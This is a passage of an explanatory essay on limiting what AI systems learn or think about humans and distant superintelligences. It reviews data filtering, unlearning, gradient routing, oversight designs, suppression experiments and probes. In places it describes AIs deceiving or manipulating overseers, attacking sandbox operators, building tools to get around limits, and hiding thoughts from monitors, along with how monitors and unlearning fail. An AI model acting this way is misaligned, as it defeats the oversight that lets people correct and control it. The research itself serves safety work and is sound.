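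Another commenter doubted that anything short of quantum field theory is free of human concepts. A rule against side effects, for instance, has to say which changes to the world count, and people pick the ones they care about. The reply was that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, such as manipulation, not to remove every trace of humanity. This seems right, since an AI that knows people dislike long walks to the bus stop can't do much harm with the fact. But there was also a warning that builders who tried hard to reduce the total amount of human modeling might get AIs that did the rest through implicit human models, called proxy models, which are harder to inspect.

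### Whether oversight teaches an AI about people

Many safety plans have people supervise how an AI thinks as well as what it produces. In a conversation published in August 2021, Garrabrant and Rohin Shah of DeepMind discussed whether such supervision would teach the AI about people. Their main example was iterated amplification, a method associated with Christiano. In it, people show an AI how to break a hard problem into easier ones, and the AI learns to do this itself.

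Shah first argued that what an AI learns about people depends mainly on its task, so an AI trained this way to do physics would mostly learn physics. Garrabrant answered that the supervision would reveal a lot about people even if the task didn't. Unlike the correctness of a physics answer, a judgement about whether a line of reasoning is sensible depends on how the judge thinks.

Shah provisionally accepted this point, which he said he hadn't appreciated before. He suggested that supervising the reasoning might give a physics AI ten times as much information about humans, though he admitted he had made up the number. For a sales or marketing AI, it might add only 1%, because the job already requires so much knowledge of people.

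They still disagreed about what to do. Garrabrant thought that after perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might be able to tell whether a superintelligent AI was thinking about physics or about humans, but he had no hope of telling whether an AI thinking about humans was trying to manipulate them. If he is right, a ban on all thinking about humans would be much easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone. He said the 2019 essay had left out this argument, which he now considered the strongest.

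But an AI without such supervision would need something like evolution to discover how to reason, and might end up thinking in ways nobody understands. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and thought a plan based on it was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant wanted researchers to study both approaches because their risks are different.

A commenter on the 2019 essay had given an example of why this could matter. Suppose an AI has three safeguards, each of which works 60% of the time in an accident, and any one of them is enough. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If they always fail together, the chance is only 60%.

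### Hiding information about people

Builders could also give an AI some information about people but hide the details it would need to predict them. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano (2021) considers this as a way to make an AI answer questions honestly. If people reward the answers that seem right to them, the AI might learn to say what a person would say instead of what it knows. If it couldn't predict people well, answering honestly might be easier for it.

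Christiano decided that this probably wasn't a good approach. The AI would see things people had made and could learn from them how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. Even if the builders hid all these things, their questions and the answers they rewarded would show the AI how people understand the world. He was also uneasy about any safety method that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated machine. He compared this to "security through obscurity", where a system is secure only as long as nobody finds out how it works. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people.

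Commenters on the essay considered training the AI to forget facts about people. A second program would try to extract these facts from the AI's internal activity, and the builders would adjust the AI until the program failed. To test whether the AI had forgotten, they would need a second program that didn't already know the facts. If the AI were forgetting an arbitrary secret, they could repeat the training with many different secrets and see whether the program ever did better than chance. They can't do this with facts about people because they can't vary human nature. They could use a program with little time or computing power to learn about people for itself, but then the AI might only hide its knowledge well enough to fool a weak program, rather than forget it.

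### Systems trained on mathematics, code or physical data

Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained in an artificial world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Today's leading AI systems learn from huge amounts of human writing, so it is too late to keep human minds out of them from the start. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that such systems changed people's political views more than elite debaters did and were over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Their advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster, which doesn't show that they understood individuals better.

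The proposal might still work for narrower systems. In 2020, Evan Hubinger described a design called STEM AI. Builders train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, then inspect its internal activity to make sure it isn't reasoning about anything outside its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs.

Some data would suit this better than others because it reveals less about people. Measurements of proteins or crystals reveal little beyond what someone chose to measure. A mathematics problem reveals what its author found interesting, but a program can generate problems that nobody chose. Code is much worse, because programmers write it partly for each other, using names and comments to explain what they want and what they expect users to do.

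Shah thought that AI could almost certainly do some superhuman science without human models, and gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He doubted that an AI could be trained this way to reason well about science in general, because learning reasoning from humans is so much easier. Garrabrant was more hopeful, but when a participant asked how such an AI could help make other AI safe, he had no good answer. He had suggested earlier that such an AI might develop brain-scanning technology.

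Shah also expected the safety advantage to shrink as the AI became more capable. An AI only somewhat smarter than people couldn't easily deceive them if it had never learned about them. A far more capable AI with goals might seek more resources, study the outside world and quickly learn enough about people to deceive them.

The AI might not even need to know that the people running its sandbox were human. Another participant pointed out that it could reason about agents in general and attack whoever was running the sandbox. Garrabrant and Shah both thought that the safest version would exclude agents in general. That would be difficult for an AI trained on mathematics, which includes game theory and decision theory. Those theories could also lead it to reason about distant superintelligences, even if it had never seen any human writing.

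Yoshua Bengio's research group has taken almost the opposite approach, keeping the models of people and trying to remove the AI's goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from statements in ordinary language, labelled with their context, and estimates how probable other statements are. The paper gives a formal argument that the system could honestly predict people and other agents without choosing its answers to achieve a goal. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that the predictor is not trained to act in the world or hold a conversation.

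If the argument holds, the predictor could know how to manipulate its programmers but have no reason to. That would achieve one of the behaviorist AI's five aims without excluding human minds. It wouldn't by itself prevent mindcrime, since a detailed model of a person might be conscious whether or not the AI has goals. It also wouldn't rule out models of distant superintelligences, and Matolcsi's oracle gave a misleading forecast about war even though it was honest and had no goals.

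## Keeping a topic out of what the AI learns

The AI in Yudkowsky's original texts considers hypotheses, scores them against the evidence and chooses actions by expected utility, so one can imagine its builders forbidding some of the hypotheses. But nobody writes out the hypotheses of today's leading AI systems. A language model is a neural network, which is a huge collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. After each batch, the training program works out how a small change to each parameter would have affected the predictions. The list of these effects is called the gradient. The program then nudges every parameter in the direction that would have improved the predictions.

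What the network learns about aliens is spread across billions of parameters that also store everything else it has learned, so its builders can't simply find the alien part and delete it. They can instead leave a topic out of the training data so that the network never learns it, or let the network learn the topic and then train it to forget. They want the AI that manages a household budget to lack the concept of a freezer, not just to avoid mentioning freezers.

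Most research on keeping a topic out of what a model learns aims to stop people from misusing that knowledge, for example to make weapons. It therefore measures how hard a determined person would have to work to get the knowledge back. For a task AI, it matters more whether the AI would get the knowledge back by itself.

### Leaving documents out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch on text without hazardous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens in a main stage, then 50 billion more carefully chosen tokens in a final stage. To find the hazardous documents, they had another language model extract key terms from about 24,000 relevant papers. Their stronger filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main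 stage and 9.36% in the final stage. A weaker version passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier, which rejected only about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably drop. A model can get 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so O'Brien and colleagues had to remove the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

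The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. One of those safeguards scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid that safeguard, but it didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subject. This second result is more relevant to a task AI, because nobody running the strawberry AI would deliberately teach it about aliens, but they might well update it with a year of laboratory records.

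O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the subject, hoping this would make the models harder to teach than if they knew nothing about it. It didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that even incorrect text about biology made the models more familiar with its concepts. Builders who replace real astronomy with made-up astronomy might similarly make their AI think about other galaxies more readily.

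A filter can also remove individual words and phrases from otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this with medical terms, as a stand-in for something dangerous, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an ordinary one trained with about one 30th of the computing power. Models can learn from even small traces of a topic. GPT-2 was trained on English documents, and it learned basic French from the little French that some of them quoted.

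The models without medical knowledge could still recognize medical text almost as well as ordinary models. Rathi and Radford also trained them to refuse medical questions, and the models whose data had no medical words at all learned this better than an ordinary model. They seemed to distinguish words they had learned from words they hadn't, since they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. So an AI may be able to tell that a topic is unfamiliar without knowing what the topic is. That partly answers the worry that an AI with no concept of a topic couldn't tell when to avoid it, but a curious AI could use the same ability to find what had been kept from it.

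### Filtering out discussion of AI

The experiment closest to the original proposal removed text about AI from the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that language models learn to misbehave partly by reading about AIs that misbehave. They trained models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*, again on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material.

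Tice and colleagues' blocklist removed any document containing terms such as "HAL 9000", "large language models", or the names of AI companies and AI safety organizations such as MIRI. Other terms counted only in combination, so a document that mentioned a robot could stay unless it also contained a word like "dangerous" or "manipulates". They wanted the list to catch all 230 sample documents that they had labelled as showing an intelligent non-human in conflict with people, while flagging less than a tenth of the data. It flagged 9.30% of the web text and 7.88% of the later material, including a news story about military ethics illustrated with a robot that finds land mines. Such a list would presumably also catch most of what people have written about distant superintelligences, because that writing tends to mention AI and threats together.

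They compared four training mixes:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary text, including whatever it said about AI.
- **Filtered:** the same text without the flagged documents, with other documents repeated to make up the length.
- **Bad examples added:** unfiltered text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs choose a harmful action.
- **Good examples added:** unfiltered text plus about as many artificial documents in which AIs choose the right action.

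The models answered 4,174 questions that each described a situation and offered an AI two actions, one of them misaligned. For instance, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Of these, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the artificial documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and no artificial documents covered them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. It also shows the average score on seven tests of general ability.

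| Training mix | Articles | Textbook | Articles, after post-training | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 49% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 48% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 46% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 45% |

Filtering helped and lowered general ability by only about one point, but adding good examples helped far more, even on the textbook questions. Doing both brought the misalignment rate to 4% on each set of questions, but most of the extra benefit disappeared after post-training. The good examples also worked when Tice and colleagues added them only in a short extra stage at the end. The model then chose the misaligned action about 1% of the time before post-training and 9% afterwards.

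The model that read bad examples behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behavior more easily if the model has already seen many examples of it. The good examples may work for a related reason, since they often show an AI considering the harmful action and deciding against it. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AIs in such situations. Its answers on personality tests were closer to random, and it scored higher than the unfiltered model on unpleasant traits, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave.

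If the same is true of extortion, an AI that has read about distant minds making threats and AIs refusing them might be safer than one that has read about neither. That would be a reason to teach the AI to refuse threats rather than keep it ignorant of them. But the experiment measured what models choose, not what they think about, and refusing a threat wouldn't prevent mindcrime or stop a hostile model from escaping.

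The evidence also comes from small models choosing between two options. All four kinds of model became broadly misaligned when Tice and colleagues trained them further on bad medical, financial or sports advice, so the good examples didn't make them robust in general.

### Removing what the AI has already learned

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many researchers have tried to remove a topic from a finished model, which they call "unlearning". A typical method trains the model a little further to predict text about the unwanted topic badly, while also training it on other text to preserve its other abilities. A well-known alternative, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards random noise whenever it processes text about the topic.

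After unlearning, the model usually looks ignorant, but the knowledge is easy to restore. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which Łucki and colleagues trained a model on just ten unrelated examples and restored most of the abilities that RMU had removed. They concluded that existing methods mostly obscure knowledge instead of erasing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes several other studies that found the techniques fragile.

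Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compared unlearning with filtering. They trained small models on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, then measured how much biology text it took for each model to match one that had never lost the subject. It took 13 million tokens after unlearning with RMU, 85 million when they had filtered out the biology articles, and 92 million when they had also filtered out medicine, chemistry and earth science. Rathi and Radford found a similar gap, which grew with the size of the model.

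Unlearning may be easy to reverse partly because of where the methods make their changes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that unlearning methods mostly alter the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, which further training easily restores, and leave the weaker patterns alone. Unlearning lasted longer with a method that targets the weaker patterns. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also resisted relearning better than several older ones, though not as well as retraining the model without the unwanted data.

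Unlearning can also damage a model's knowledge of other subjects. According to the survey, a model may treat words from the removed topic as triggers and answer badly when they appear in an innocent question. If the builders of the strawberry AI removed a topic that uses words like "signal", "colony" and "growth", the AI might become worse at cell biology.

### Confining a topic to parts that builders can delete

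Builders could also let the network learn the topic but control where it stores what it learns. This is called "gradient routing", because it controls which parameters each document is allowed to change. Shilov and colleagues used a version that works as follows:

1. The builders reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted topic. For biology, this was 64 of the 4,096 processing units in each layer and one of the 32 attention heads, which are components that relate words to each other.
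2. When the network reads a document labelled as biology, only the reserved part changes.
3. When it reads a document labelled as safe, the training program switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to do without it.
4. Documents without a reliable label can change any part of the network.
5. After training, the builders set the reserved part to zero.

Teaching biology back to the resulting model took 92 million tokens, exactly as many as with the strictest filter. However, training the model to the same level of general knowledge took about 5% more computing power.

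The main advantage is that the builders don't have to find every document. Once the reserved part has learned something about a topic, the model relies mostly on it to predict further text about that topic, so unlabelled documents mostly change the reserved part too. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the rest of the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked through, whereas a filter that missed the same documents would have let all of it through. Larger models leaked less, although the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

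Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took a similar approach with models of up to 5 billion parameters. They gave each of four subjects, such as virology and nuclear physics, its own removable module. Each module can be on or off, so one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 models. They scored what was left of a removed subject as the fraction of ordinary training that would have produced the same ability. When half the training data had no labels, the score was 0.60 with removable modules and 0.85 with filtering. Even 0.60 is far from zero, because much of what helps a model predict a physics paper is knowledge of ordinary English.

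Researchers have since tried gradient routing on larger models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments on models with 32 billion parameters, and on models with 8 billion that learn by trial and error. But Roland and colleagues warn that perhaps no method can cleanly separate a topic from others that overlap with it. They also don't know whether the separation survives post-training.

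The builders of a task AI could label a few hundred essays about distant superintelligences and hope that the reserved part absorbs the rest. This might work for similar essays, but probably not for a cosmology lecture or a textbook chapter on bargaining, which don't look like the labelled essays yet contain much of what the AI would need to reach the same idea.

### Filling the gap from hints

Even a filter that removes every explicit mention of a topic leaves hints in other documents. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could combine such hints in *Connecting the Dots*. They trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on statements about the distance between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One statement put it 16,900 km from Sydney, which only places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance narrows it down to about two points, and a third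 usually settles which one. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the distances contained small errors, so no single document revealed which city it was.

The city was Paris. The researchers then asked the model which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there, without showing it the distances again or letting it reason in writing. It did clearly better than a model would by guessing from the general pattern of the answers. It had apparently worked out the city's location during training and connected this with what it had already learned about Paris. Someone monitoring its written reasoning would not have seen this.

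In other tests, models inferred that a coin was biased from the results of individual tosses, or described a mathematical function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs. They were unreliable and never learned some functions, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both tried. Both models are now several generations old, so builders should expect current models to fill in larger gaps, although a hidden theory is much harder to infer than a hidden city.

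Models can also learn about themselves this way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a study in which researchers trained models to choose risky options, and the models then described themselves as risky, though no document had told them so. This makes it harder for builders to exclude the AI's own mind as a topic, since the AI's behavior also provides hints. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), some models also absorb more from sources whose claims fit the rest of their data, so a few planted falsehoods may not hide a fact that the other documents imply.

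Anyone who talks to the AI can also supply what is missing. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, and filtered models that had seemed to lack the knowledge did well when given a summary of the paper that contained each answer. The safeguard that scrambles internal activity stopped models from using the summaries, but it too failed if someone first trained the model further on the subject. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even perfect removal isn't enough, because a model can use the removed knowledge as soon as someone puts it back in the prompt.

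This is a bigger problem for an AI that reasons in writing before it acts. Whatever it writes becomes part of the text it works from, so it can supply the missing passage itself. A filtered model couldn't summarize a biology paper it had never seen, because the paper reports experiments, but it could write out an argument that needs none.

### An idea that needs no documents

Filtering probably works on hazardous biology largely because people discovered most of it in the laboratory, so a model that hasn't read the results can't deduce them. But an AI could deduce the idea of a distant superintelligence from a few ordinary beliefs: the universe is very large, intelligence has evolved at least once, intelligent beings can build intelligent machines, and agents with goals try to predict and influence each other. Textbooks on physics, biology and game theory contain nearly all of this, and the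 belief about machines is obvious to any AI that knows it is an AI.

People have come up with such ideas independently, as Nelson and Elga did with their simulation threats. An AI that can invent the biotechnology needed to copy a strawberry could presumably do the same.

The builders could try to filter out the underlying beliefs too. A strawberry AI might manage without cosmology or game theory, but evolution comes up throughout cell biology, and stories, histories and news reports are full of people predicting and threatening each other. To be safe, the builders would have to list the documents the AI may read instead of those it may not, as in the design that trains only on science and mathematics. The AI would then have much less text to learn reasoning from.

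The disadvantage of such a restriction may grow as training gets larger. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text, not dangerous text. It finds that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy data, and suggests that, with enough computing power, using no filter may eventually work best. If so, a builder who discards most of the available text falls further behind with each generation of models. Large models' ability to learn from noisy data should also make them better at using any hints a filter has missed.

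It is unclear how well filters will work on much larger models. In the experiments of Rathi and Radford and of Roland and colleagues, filtering became more effective as models grew, but the largest had 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a whole subject from the few samples that slip through. A filter that catches 99% of the documents on a topic misses 1,000 out of 100,000, and 10,000 if the training data grows tenfold. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behavior stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of learning a topic, filters will have to become more accurate as the training data grows. Shilov and colleagues also note that, to catch 98% of the relevant documents, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had to flag an even larger number of irrelevant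 ones.

Filtering could still make the idea harder to reach. An AI that hasn't read the arguments about distant superintelligences must work them out instead of recalling them in one step. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model would have to reason at length about a topic missing from its training, which gives a monitor more chances to notice. The AI might also stop at a vague idea that other minds exist, without working out what one of them would demand. That might be enough for a week-long task that has nothing to do with aliens.

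Unlearning offers less protection, because an AI that forgets the arguments still has all the beliefs from which it could reconstruct them. If the AI keeps learning from its own work, it would relearn the idea each time it reconstructed them. Neither method could remove the simulators that Christiano imagined inside the universal prior, because they are there before the predictor receives any data.

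## Stopping a line of thought while the AI is running

If builders can't keep the idea of a distant superintelligence out of an AI, they might still be able to interrupt the AI's reasoning before it works out what such a mind would demand.

### Rerouting problems or approving subjects

Arbital's two designs for a behaviorist AI would stop a line of thought in different ways. The first AI monitors its own modeling problems. If one might become a problem of modeling a mind, the AI sends it to a special class of permitted models.

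Suppose the strawberry AI is working out why its growth medium arrives late on Fridays. It starts with the traffic and the distance to the warehouse, which it is allowed to model in detail. If these don't explain the delay, it would naturally consider what the driver does on Friday afternoons. The detector then detects that the question is about a person, and from that point the AI may use only a table of past arrival times for each weekday. It can still predict the delay and order a day earlier without learning what the driver was doing.

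The AI doesn't need any permitted models of distant superintelligences. It could just drop the question, since its other beliefs hardly depend on aliens.

The second AI consists of algorithms that people understand, and it doesn't modify itself much. In Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, its power might come from a very large computing cluster, while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is trying to solve. If they also have to approve each new subject before the AI may think about it, they can withhold approval for distant superintelligences and ways to manipulate programmers. The article suggests that this might largely keep the AI from thinking about those subjects, provided that it never gets around the list of approved ones, even by accident.

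Having people approve each request would take a lot of work, especially if the AI tried to open a new area for modeling humans once a second, as Arbital imagines. That makes 86,400 requests a day. If each check takes one minute, 60 people have to be checking at any moment, or 180 people a day in eight-hour shifts. If each check takes ten minutes, the daily total rises to 1,800 people. The approvers would also make mistakes. If they should refuse one request in a thousand but wrongly approve 1% of those, about six forbidden areas get through every week.

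The builders could reduce the load by approving broader subjects. A single approval of "physics" would replace thousands of narrower ones, but it would include cosmology, which might lead the AI to reason about other civilizations. They could also have a program approve subjects, but the program would need the same ability to recognize forbidden subjects as the detector in the first design.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether anyone would build the second AI. Christiano considered it one more inefficient system that could survive only if the world agreed not to build faster ones, and he expected the world to agree only if people thought the situation was extraordinarily dire. Yudkowsky replied that the design matters if a large organization, perhaps with somewhat better algorithms than its rivals, can give up the benefits of self-improvement and still be first. The organization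 could then run well-understood algorithms on a huge amount of computing power and read the AI's thoughts fairly easily.

Today's language models only partly fit this description. People understand the algorithm that trains them, but not most of what the resulting parameters do. An approver has to be able to tell what the AI is thinking about before approving that line of thought.

Even an AI with well-understood algorithms could find a way around its limits. People can't rewire their brains, but they invented calculators to do arithmetic differently. An AI that isn't allowed to model minds might similarly build a tool that does it. According to Arbital, constant supervision might catch most such cases, but not all.

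### Four safeguards on one design task

Yudkowsky's fictional 2022 list contains four principles that could limit an AI's thinking. To see how they would work together, suppose the strawberry AI has to design a molecular manipulator, a machine that picks up and places single molecules.

The first method is *whitelisting*, in which the builders allow the AI to use only chemistry, mechanics, the theory of heat and a few other subjects. While looking for a good gripper, the AI might ask what designs other civilizations would have settled on, since the best one may be the same everywhere. It doesn't pursue this question because other civilizations aren't on the list, so the builders don't need to have foreseen the question and forbidden it.

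*Domaining*, or keeping fields of knowledge apart, handles the information the AI needs about its users. One part of the AI reads their request and sets how far the manipulator may misplace a molecule. It passes only this number to the part that designs the gripper, which doesn't receive any record of who asked or why. If the builders allow ten possible settings, the number carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information about the users.

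The third principle is a *probability floor*. The AI ignores any possibility whose probability is below a set level. The list suggests 0.0001%, or one in a million. The AI has to design for heat shaking a molecule loose 2% of the time, but not for a one in a billion chance that a meteorite hits the laboratory that day. Since the list also keeps utilities between 0 and 1, ignoring one such possibility changes a plan's expected utility by less than a millionth. If a possibility below the floor still seems important enough to affect the plan, something has gone wrong, and the AI should stop and report an error.

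The floor works only if the AI divides up the possibilities sensibly. Any exact sequence of 20 coin tosses has a probability of just under one in a million (1/2²⁰), yet one of them has to happen. So the AI must apply the floor to broader possibilities, such as getting more than 12 heads.

The floor could also backfire if the AI already believes in simulators. Under the self-indication assumption, a 1% chance of a billion simulated copies means 10 million expected copies and one original. The AI's probability of being the original is then about one in 10 million. That is below the floor, so the AI would ignore the possibility that it is in the laboratory. The list describes much the same danger, in which the machine decides that the real world contains too few of its copies to be worth considering.

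The fourth principle calls for *separate questioners*, components that only raise alarms. One might check whether the finished manipulator could build copies of itself and, if so, alert the people in charge. A questioner may be somewhat more powerful than the part that designs things, and may look a year ahead when the designer looks only a day ahead. But it must not use the same algorithm as the designer, and the designer must not use its answers to improve the plan.

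Stopping the work at the first alarm matters a great deal. Suppose every design the AI produces is dangerous and the questioner misses 5% of dangerous designs. If the first alarm stops the work, a dangerous design has a 5% chance of getting through. If the designer may keep submitting new designs until one raises no alarm, the chance that one gets through within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

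The separation can't be perfect in practice, because people who stop the AI will presumably change something and start it again, so the alarms will influence later plans. Penalizing an AI for the thoughts its builders can see may also teach it to hide those thoughts rather than stop having them.

### Whether avoiding a topic requires thinking about it

An AI that steers its own thoughts away from a forbidden topic needs some representation of that topic, as does an AI that follows a rule against thinking about it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models seem to use such representations to avoid things.

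The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. A language model processes text in layers, each building on the internal activity of the one before. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the researchers worked out which pattern of activity in a given layer makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token at some later point. With this tool, which they call the Jacobian lens, they could identify the words the model was ready to produce, whether or not it went on to produce them.

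In one experiment, they wrote sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. Then they removed the pattern for "France" from some of the earlier layers in which the lens gives meaningful readings. The model could still name France when asked for the country described. But when asked for a different country, it was about five times as likely as before to answer "France" by mistake. Removing the pattern for another country had much less effect. The results, from 63 such sentences, suggest that the model uses its representation of France to avoid saying France.

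An AI that obeys a rule against thinking about distant superintelligences may need to keep the concept of them active. The concept alone may be harmless, but it would remain available whenever the AI's reasoning moved toward the topic.

### Telling a model not to think about something

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more, because they have to keep checking whether they are thinking of it. Several researchers have looked for a similar effect in language models.

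In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other trials, he told them not to think about the word. He measured how closely a model's activity during the copying matched its usual pattern for the word, and compared this with the match for other unrelated words.

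All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, though even then most represented it above the baseline. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the word's pattern had faded by the last layer, which determines the next token, while in the oldest models it was still present there. The newer models can therefore represent a concept without it affecting what they write, which makes their text less useful for detecting a forbidden thought.

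Lindsey's instructions all named the word, so the naming alone might have produced some of the activity. Gurnee and colleagues separated these effects by comparing several kinds of prompt:

- If the prompt didn't bring up the concept at all, it almost never became the lens's top reading.
- If the prompt only mentioned the concept, it appeared in most trials.
- If the prompt forbade the model to think about the concept, it appeared about as often as after a mere mention.
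- If the prompt called the concept irrelevant to the task, it appeared much less often, but still sometimes.

These results come from prompts about categories, such as citrus fruits, and about simple sums. They suggest that builders should tell a task AI that aliens have nothing to do with strawberries, instead of forbidding it to think about aliens. Better still, builders could leave aliens out of the instructions, as a whitelist would.

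*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) supports a similar approach. Telling a model not to reveal an answer it has seen can keep its writing anchored to that answer. Giving it an outline to follow works better because the outline gives it something else to focus on.

In a further test with 40 concepts, telling the model not to think about a concept failed in nearly every trial. When Gurnee and colleagues told it not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge, the lens showed "bridge", and also "damn". Across all the concepts, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively suggest that the trained model registers its own failure, though they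 haven't shown that the failure causes these words. If it does, a monitor could watch for signs of failed suppression even when it can't recognize the forbidden topic.

Simpler tests on smaller models give a similar picture. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked a model with 8 billion parameters to describe scenes such as an arctic landscape. They also trained a probe, a small program that estimates from the model's activity whether a concept is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores below are from the layer where forbidding the concept raised them most:

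| Instruction | Texts that mention the concept | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.16 |
| Don't mention it | 0% | 0.79 |
| Include it | 48% | 0.76 |

The instruction kept the concept out of the text entirely but barely reduced its activity in that layer. Some of the high score must come from the instruction itself, which names the concept. But when the researchers forbade "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" without naming the bear, the score was still 0.66. The texts were also slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than texts written without any instruction. A model told not to mention self-harm, for example, often wrote about crisis management. In most layers, though, forbidding a concept produced less activity than asking for it, so the effect is weaker than in people.

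Forbidding a word can make a model more likely to say it. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told nine open models not to mention something, then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of the models, the forbidden word was more probable soon after the instruction than after a lot of other text. GPT-OSS-20B showed little of this effect, or even the reverse. The other models were mostly older or smaller, so the problem may be less common in newer ones.

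Some models keep reasoning after their users switch thinking mode off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models with thinking mode disabled. Most of them went straight to the answer in roughly 80% to 100% of cases on yes-or-no questions, but almost never on open-ended ones. A task AI would mostly face open-ended problems, so its builders couldn't assume that disabling thinking mode had ended a line of thought.

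### Using a separate recognizer

Since an AI's own efforts to avoid a topic are unreliable, the builders might prefer a separate program that watches its activity. This program can be extremely simple. The probe that Ramnauth and Scassellati used calculates

f(h) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of numbers that describes the model's activity in one layer, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1. It has only a few thousand adjustable numbers. It can't predict what an alien would do, and nobody could extort it or hide a mind inside it.

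A probe can also detect things that the model fails to report. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers changed the internal activity of eight open models and tested whether the models could tell this from a sham change. None did noticeably better than chance. Probes trained on two of the models were right 95.8% and 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The largest of the eight models had 14 billion parameters, and more capable models do somewhat better. But when Lindsey inserted a concept into Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, they noticed and named it only about 20% of the time. Builders therefore shouldn't rely on asking an AI what it is thinking about.

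But the probe is simple only because it reads a concept that the AI already represents, so it can't work on an AI that lacks the concept. The builders also need examples to train the probe. Ramnauth and Scassellati used an average of 24 positive examples for each of 17 concepts, along with similar examples that left the concept out. To do the same for distant superintelligences, the builders would have to make the AI process sentences about them. A few short sentences are probably harmless, but a probe trained on them might be better at detecting a passing mention of aliens than the start of a dangerous calculation.

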